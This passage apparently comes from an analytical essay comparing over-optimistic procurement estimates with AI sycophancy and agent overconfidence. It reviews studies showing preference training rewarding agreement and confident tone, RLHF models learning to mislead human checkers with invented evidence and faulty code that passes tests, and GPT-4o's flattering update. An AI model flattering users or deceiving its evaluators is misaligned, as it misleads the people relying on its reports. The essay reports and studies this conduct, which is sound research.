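Agreement is not always a fault, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, allowed for this by having an AI system classify users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on. In the dataset that Sharma's team used, judges chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on AI answers, the gap was 8.6 points, and in a dataset with judges from five countries it was only 1.5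 points. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

When users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while the judges from five countries slightly favoured disagreement. Higher stakes roughly doubled the preference for agreement on Chatbot Arena and nearly eliminated it in the dataset that Sharma's team had used. It is therefore risky to use the preferences of paid judges or website visitors to predict those of a committee of officials.

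Training on preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of open models at successive stages of training and found that sycophancy was largely in place before preference training began. On most tests, preference training added little or nothing. The four most sycophantic datasets were all collections of example answers. Sharma's team had also noticed some sycophancy before the last stage of training. An AI system could pick up optimism the same way. If it learned to write business cases from real ones, it would imitate documents whose cost estimates were, by Gray's measure, far too low on average.

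A system's knowledge of its user also affects how often it agrees. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models. A system could therefore tailor its answers to a particular admiral even if its original judges did not prefer agreement.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company had given too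 much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings.

This was OpenAI's own diagnosis, not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that people can reward an answer immediately and later dislike the habit that the reward creates. An approver who welcomes a low estimate may similarly regret it when the bill arrives.

### Answers that sound sure

A plan can be optimistic because it leaves out doubts, even if it agrees with no one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for phrases that expressed certainty ("I'm sure") or doubt ("I'm not certain, but maybe"). In direct comparisons, judges chose doubtful answers 9 per cent less often than plain ones and 8 per cent less often than answers that expressed certainty. They also slightly preferred plain answers to emphatically certain ones, which suggests a dislike of doubt rather than a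 liking for certainty.

An open reward model trained on these datasets showed the same pattern more strongly. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, certain ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. If the same is true of plans, one that simply puts the ship's cost at £300 million would score higher than one that gives a range. Gray found that many British business cases also lacked a full range, and this kind of training could teach an AI system to leave it out.

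Approvers would probably read an estimate without a range as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People said they would rely on answers that expressed neither certainty nor doubt about 90 per cent of the time, as often as on answers that claimed certainty. When an answer expressed doubt, they chose to look it up about 90 per cent of the time.

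In a longer version of the game, players learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had been right to rely on the answer. One group, for whom the system's tone was a reliable guide throughout, made the right choice 97 per cent of the time. A second group saw five wrong answers that sounded certain during the first 20 rounds, and scored only 86 per cent in the remaining rounds, although the system's tone had become reliable. A third group, who saw five correct answers that sounded doubtful, recovered to 98 per cent. Misplaced confidence seems to harm players' later choices more than misplaced doubt does, though each group had only 25 people and the researchers excluded the weakest fifth of players.

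Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models more directly. They made two copies of the same answer that differed only in a random confidence score, which was between 7 and 10 on one copy and between 0 and 3 on the other. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when judges had originally rejected the answer.

This result seems to conflict with the finding that judges don't particularly favour certainty. But Leng and colleagues compared high confidence with low, so the reward models may have been penalising low confidence rather than rewarding high confidence. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models probably applied a pattern learned from words to the scores.

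The researchers reduced the habit by retraining a reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, then using it to train a language model. On a set of maths problems, this narrowed the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy by 6.4 points compared with ordinary training, and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. These were small models from 2024, so later systems may not improve by the same amount.

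### Wrong answers that people accept

Training could also make a bad plan more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people to check answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes for each. Another 10, all students with programming experience, checked computer programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups saw a model's work from before and after preference-style training, without knowing which was which.

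The training barely improved the work, but checkers approved more of it. In two versions of the story task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent and from 47 to 70 per cent. In the programming task it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The trained model became better at inventing evidence for wrong answers, including statistics, and at writing faulty programs that passed the checkers' simple tests. The checkers earned more for correct judgements, so they had a reason to be careful.

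These numbers are probably a poor guide to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model in the story task never saw the story. The language model saw only an extract, which was too short for it to work out the answer to about 87 per cent of the questions. When they supplied the full story and used a newer language model in one version of the task, training raised its accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the tests with human checkers.

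The original set-up still resembles a committee judging a ship's cost without seeing the bills for earlier ships. A reward model that can't check an answer can only reward how convincing it sounds. But when Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again and kept the newer language model, the model's accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as its score rose. Missing information therefore kept the model from learning to answer correctly, but was not enough on its own to reproduce the original result.

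### Plans from an AI agent

Approving a plan differs from reviewing an answer because a plan's faults may not appear until someone carries it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people who used an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as write text. For each of six everyday tasks, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some people could edit the plan, some could correct the agent as it worked, some could do both and the rest could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

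Three of the six plans were flawed. For the 127 people who could not edit the plans, the published averages work out as follows.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted it | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 75% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 43% |
| Setting an alarm | Sound | 96% | 92% |
| Booking flights | Sound | 85% | 94% |
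| Planning a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 15% |

On average, people trusted 87 per cent of the flawed plans and the same share of the sound ones, so their approval was almost no indication of whether a plan was good.

The currency task is the clearest case. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. Participants had learned about the one-action limit in a tutorial, but it was new to them and the plan was otherwise clear and logical. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

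Trust in the other flawed plans was more reasonable than it looks. Although He and colleagues counted anyone who trusted the credit card plan as mistaken, it produced the right outcome three quarters of the time. The Japan plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, so a reviewer who judged the plan correctly could still have been wrong about the outcome.

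Letting people edit the plans did not make them better judges. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. A few repaired the currency plan, raising its success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But others spoiled sound plans, and average quality fell slightly. Asking busy officials to review an AI system's plan might give a ministry little protection unless the officials know what to look for.

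Participants in the experiment gained nothing from approving a plan. They earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct outcome, so any interest they had was in finding the faults. Their trust is therefore evidence of honest error, and it means that an AI system's optimistic plan could pass review even if no approver wanted it to be optimistic.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the paper appeared. Newer systems would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The tasks were also much simpler than buying a ship, and no real money was at stake. All three flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated riskiest, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of risk.

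People who saw more risk in a task were less likely to trust the plan for it (correlation −0.29). A system trained to win approval might therefore learn to play down risk. But the participants judged the risk themselves, and the agent gave them no risk estimate that the researchers could vary.

### From confident tone to low figures

These experiments show that people dislike expressions of doubt, sometimes reward agreement and often trust a plausible plan. None of them varied the cost or risk figures in a plan while keeping everything else the same, so they do not show that people prefer a plan that understates its cost. The closest result is that reward models favoured high confidence scores, since a confidence of 9 out of 10 is a claim that the risk of error is low. But that result is about reward models rather than people, and about the risk of a wrong answer rather than a failed project.

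People may prefer low costs more strongly than a confident tone, because tone adds nothing to a plan, but a low cost is a real advantage if the figure is right. Suppose a judge sees one plan for a supply ship at £300 million and another at £450 million, and can't check either figure. The judge can reasonably choose the cheaper plan. Choices like this train the reward model to give lower figures higher scores, and the AI system can lower its figure without finding a cheaper way to build the ship. Training could therefore produce low estimates even if none of the judges were biased.

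Judges might also distrust a figure that looks too good, which would count against favourable answers. A developer need not rely on judges where it can check the outcome. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on whether its answers were correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often. To train a model this way on ship estimates, a developer would have to use the costs of finished ships, because the true cost of a new one takes years to emerge.

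A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers could show judges the same plan with a cost of either £300 million or £450 million, and give half the judges the bills for the three earlier ships. The judges would rate the plan and earn a bonus for spotting unrealistic estimates. If judges without the bills preferred the cheaper version, that would show little, since a cheaper ship is better if the figure is true. But if judges with the bills still rated it higher, they would be rewarding a figure they had good reason to doubt, even though, unlike a buyer, they had no ship to gain.

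## Would people who approve AI plans gain from optimistic ones?

People who approve AI plans at work, unlike paid judges, often have something to gain from going ahead. A manager may have promised the board results from AI, or a programmer may want to finish by Friday. Whether they would welcome an optimistic plan depends largely on who bears the loss if it fails. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have found that AI agents overstate their chances of success. We have much less evidence about what approvers do with such forecasts, so the case that they would welcome them rests mostly on an analogy with procurement.

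### AI proposals and human decisions

In 2023 Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher, proposed an "open agency" model for using AI on large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. People would divide the work among several AI systems instead of relying on one to set goals, make a plan and carry it out. Some systems would propose various plans, others would criticise and compare them, and others would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. For example, a navy could ask for ten designs for a supply ship, have other systems check each design's estimated cost against the bills for earlier ships, and then choose one.

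Drexler wrote of "human guidance" and of critics that help to select plans, but he did not describe a person who approves them. If we add one, the arrangement looks much like procurement. The AI system that proposes the plan acts as the supplier, the critics as independent estimators, and the person as the approver. In an ordinary company, the sponsor, who asked for the plan, may also be the approver.

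The safeguards Drexler describes depend on varied and independent critics, but he pointed out that he was describing roles, and that large models could fill any or all of them. A critic built on the same model as the planner may make the same mistakes. Dividing the work among AI systems also does not change the approver's own interests, and the approver may choose the critics.

### How well do AI agents forecast their own success?

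In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model attempted each task, while other copies estimated its chance of success before, during and after the work. All three models greatly overestimated that chance.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after seeing the finished work | Chance of rating a success above a failure, before the work | The same chance, after the work |
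|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

The last two columns show how well the forecasts separated good work from bad, where guessing would score 50 per cent. An approver would see a forecast made before the work. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts at that stage averaged 99 per cent. The other two models were less overconfident before the work than after it.

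The earlier forecasts also separated successes from failures slightly better, though with only 100 tasks this could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible finished work reassures the reviewer. In one task, a model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the forecast chance of success was 45 per cent, because the agent might not know the setting's exact name. A copy that saw the finished code raised the forecast to 82 per cent, but the code failed.

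Overconfidence also leads to bad choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 if it succeeded or lose $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, but its choices were roughly rational given its estimates. A well-meaning approver who trusted those estimates would make the same mistakes.

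Some models learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 was also shown its failures, but it hardly changed and made almost no profit. These models are now old, and those in Kaddour's study are no longer the newest, so current systems may do better. But Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models did not generally forecast better, except among the Claude models.

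*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 237 user reports of agents that sounded too certain, though complaints can't show how often this happens. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent on a long machine-learning project that predicted its results "should improve substantially" when they were near zero. It later described its system as "in strong state" when the average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. This example comes from a single project.

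### Costs too low, times too high

AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to inspect 500 software problems and forecast how many tokens they would use to fix each one. All eight tended to forecast too few. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, so the forecasts were only a rough guide to which tasks would be expensive. Forecasting is difficult partly because costs vary by chance. When an agent attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest.

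The agents' ranges were also too narrow. In *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), agents gave ranges that should have contained the actual token use 90 per cent of the time but did so only 53 per cent of the time. The British defence projects in Gray's review did about as badly against dates they were supposed to have a 90 per cent chance of meeting.

Agents' estimates of time, by contrast, tend to be too pessimistic. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models' forecasts were four to seven times too long, often minutes for tasks that took seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents, including GPT-6 Astra, and also found that they mostly overestimated how long they would run. Perhaps the models have learned how long such work takes people.

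If training had taught agents to give whatever figure would win approval, their time forecasts should be too short. Some are too long, which suggests that at least some of the errors do not come from pressure to win approval. All these forecasts are about an agent's own work on a computer, so they are weak evidence of how well it would estimate the cost of building a ship.

### What the approver stands to gain

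Suppose an AI agent proposes to replace a company's billing software. The company will gain £50,000 if the plan works and lose £100,000 if it fails. The true chance of success is 60 per cent, but the agent puts it at 90 per cent. In thousands of pounds, the plan is worth:

True value: (0.6 × 50) − (0.4 × 100) = −10

Apparent value: (0.9 × 50) − (0.1 × 100) = +35

The company should refuse the plan, but the forecast makes it look good. Suppose the manager who decides has promised to show results from AI. Launching the project is worth £5,000 to her whatever happens, and she bears a tenth of the eventual gain or loss. Even if she knows that the true chance is 60 per cent, which gives the company an expected loss of £10,000, approval is worth £4,000 to her (5 − 0.1 × 10, in thousands of pounds). Her gain disappears only when her share of the result reaches half (5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0).

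She can gain from worse plans when her share is smaller. Without any reward for launching, the company itself would need a 67 per cent chance of success to break even.

| Manager's share of the result | Chance of success at which she breaks even |
|---|---|
| All | 63% |
| Half | 60% |
| A quarter | 53% |
| A tenth | 33% |
| A twentieth | 0% |

An approver with a tenth of the result at stake would gain slightly from approving a plan with a 35 per cent chance of success, the rate at which GPT-5.2-Codex solved Kaddour's tasks. With a twentieth at stake, she would lose nothing on average by approving a plan that was certain to fail.

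So this manager would approve the plan without a false forecast, and needs one only because of other people. A finance director who would refuse the plan at 60 per cent may sign it at 90 per cent, and if the plan fails, the manager can say that she relied on the forecast. If nobody checks her decision or blames her afterwards, she gains nothing from the optimistic figure.

A manager who bears the whole result would refuse at 60 per cent, because she would expect to lose £5,000 even after counting her reward for launching. At 90 per cent she would expect to gain £40,000 and would approve. An accurate forecast would correct her decision, but the manager who bears a tenth of the result would still approve unless somebody else saw the forecast and could stop her.

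These numbers are invented and show only how an approver could gain from a bad plan. The result depends on the £5,000, because a manager who gained nothing from launching would refuse the plan however small her share of the loss. To apply the example to real approvers, we need to know whether they get such a reward and how much of the loss they bear.

### Programmers, managers and executives

In procurement, low estimates are common when the approver gains from starting the project, other people bear the later losses, cancellation is rare, and independent estimates are missing or ignored. The table applies these conditions to three people who might approve an AI plan. Its entries are based on reasoning rather than measurements.

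| Condition | Programmer using a coding agent | Manager told to show results from AI | Executive or official approving a large programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from starting | Less work today | Progress towards a target | An announcement, a budget or a promotion |
| Who bears a failure | Mostly the programmer | Partly reviewers and later maintainers | Often successors, customers or taxpayers |
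| Cancellation | Easy | Easy, but embarrassing | Expensive once contracts exist |
| Independent estimate | Tests, often within minutes | Available, if somebody has time | Slower, and easy to leave out |

The parallel is weakest for the programmer. If an agent's plan for a new feature fails, she usually finds out the same day and has to fix it herself, whereas an official who approves a ship may never see how even one plan turns out. The programmer also learns quickly whether to believe the agent. If it gives each of ten plans a 90 per cent chance of working and only six work, she has good reason to stop trusting its forecasts, because sound forecasts would produce a result that poor only about once in 80 times.

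Cheap cancellation can also turn a bad plan into a good one. If the company can stop the billing project as soon as it starts to fail, losing £10,000 instead of £100,000, the plan is worth £26,000 at its true 60 per cent chance of success. The approver then doesn't need an optimistic forecast. Catching 28 per cent of failures early is enough to break even.

It would be risky to let the agent decide when to stop, though. Kaddour and colleagues asked for new forecasts when each task was a quarter, half and three quarters done. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell on 97 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.2-Codex's on 71 per cent, but confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Barkan and colleagues, using different tasks and older Claude models, found that confidence tended to rise during the work. In neither case could an approver rely on the agent's confidence to decide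 whether to cancel, and tests of the work itself would be a better guide.

Even a programmer may not bear all the consequences of a mistake. Her employer may pay for the tokens, including those an agent uses on a failed attempt, and a colleague may have to maintain the code after she leaves. The more the consequences fall on others, the more her position resembles the manager's.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

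*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of work under pressure to show results from AI. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company had accepted). The study followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting about twice as many changes as before the order.

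The share of changes that reviewers accepted fell gradually from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. If the target had made reviewers careless, we would expect both shares to have risen. This is evidence against the idea that people under pressure to use AI will approve whatever it produces.

But people checked the work less. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer gave about as many written reviews a month as before, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

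Calling this complicity would be unfair. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. Reviewers may approve a change without comment because they are overloaded or because they want the target met, and the records don't show which.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they do not claim that it stayed the same. Reversals miss faults that nobody has noticed, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble years later. Their quality measures would therefore miss the delayed losses that matter most in procurement. The company also let its staff use AI without spending limits and had many new projects, where AI helped most, so results may differ at other companies.

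The target also left out the cost of the tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, by then the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856, while output per developer rose by about 70 per cent. The extra output may well have been worth the money, and nobody seems to have hidden the cost. But a manager judged only by the number of merged changes would have had little reason to mention it.

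Evidence from this company helps show whether pressure makes approvers careless, but it provides little evidence of whether they welcome optimistic plans. The reviewers were looking at finished code, which they could read and test. He and colleagues did not record what the agents had predicted beforehand, or whether managers preferred the more hopeful predictions.

The personal stakes can be higher elsewhere. He and colleagues cite the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. An engineer there might plausibly have had more to fear from rejecting an agent's plan than from approving a poor one, though this is an inference from incentives and not a finding about which plans anyone approved.

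### Large programmes

The parallel with procurement is strongest for executives and officials who approve large programmes. An AI system may plan a supply ship in an afternoon, but the shipyard will still take years to build it. If AI changes only how the plan is written, the approver's incentives stay much the same.

AI could make some of the old problems worse. When a system can propose hundreds of plans, the approver is more likely to pick one whose estimate happens to be too favourable, as the optimiser's curse predicts. An official can also blame the system instead of a colleague. Both points are inferred from how the decision is structured. The study by He and colleagues looked at developers, so its results can't show how a minister or a chief executive would behave.

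However, AI also makes an untested estimate harder to excuse. A ministry short of cost specialists could once say that it had nobody to check the shipyard's figure. That excuse is weaker if a second AI system can compare the figure with the bills for earlier ships at little cost.

### Cheap second estimates

A second estimate can cost very little compared with the £100,000 that a plan could lose. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, an ordinary AI review of finished code cost $0.23, and a more sceptical one, in which the reviewer had to look for faults before giving a forecast, cost $0.52. The share of failures given at least a 70 per cent chance of success fell from 72 per cent with ordinary reviews to 45 per cent with sceptical ones.

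The reviews were still too optimistic, and for GPT-5.2-Codex the sceptical instructions lowered all the forecasts by about the same amount. A statistical adjustment based on past results reduced the typical gap between forecast and actual success rates to about 1 percentage point, compared with 30 for the sceptical reviews. Like the Treasury's percentage for optimism, the adjustment corrects the average but doesn't show which plans are bad.

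Asking several AI systems may not help much either. In 87 per cent of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. An approver who took their agreement as independent confirmation would usually have been wrong. When the reviewers had to look for faults, they agreed in only 44 per cent of cases, and 38 per cent of the shared predictions were correct.

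Records of past work are a more independent source of forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues trained a statistical model on earlier agents' runs and used it to forecast token use without asking an AI agent for an estimate. Its 90 per cent ranges contained the actual figure 82 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the agents' own ranges. Before a task began, its single best guess was no better on average than the strongest rival method's, but once the task was under way, its errors were about 28 per cent smaller. An approver would therefore get the most useful forecast after work had started, which helps only if little would be lost by cancelling then.

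Cheap estimates also make it easier to shop for a favourable one, as the admiral did when he chose the most optimistic of ten honest officers. Suppose the manager with the billing project asks for ten AI reviews, which are right on average but vary around the true 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten will average about 75 per cent, which makes a plan that should lose £10,000 look as if it will gain £13,000. At $0.52 each, the ten reviews would cost her about $5. If she shows the finance director only the highest, the figures he sees will still come from an honest review. The company could prevent this by logging every review and sending them all to the finance director.
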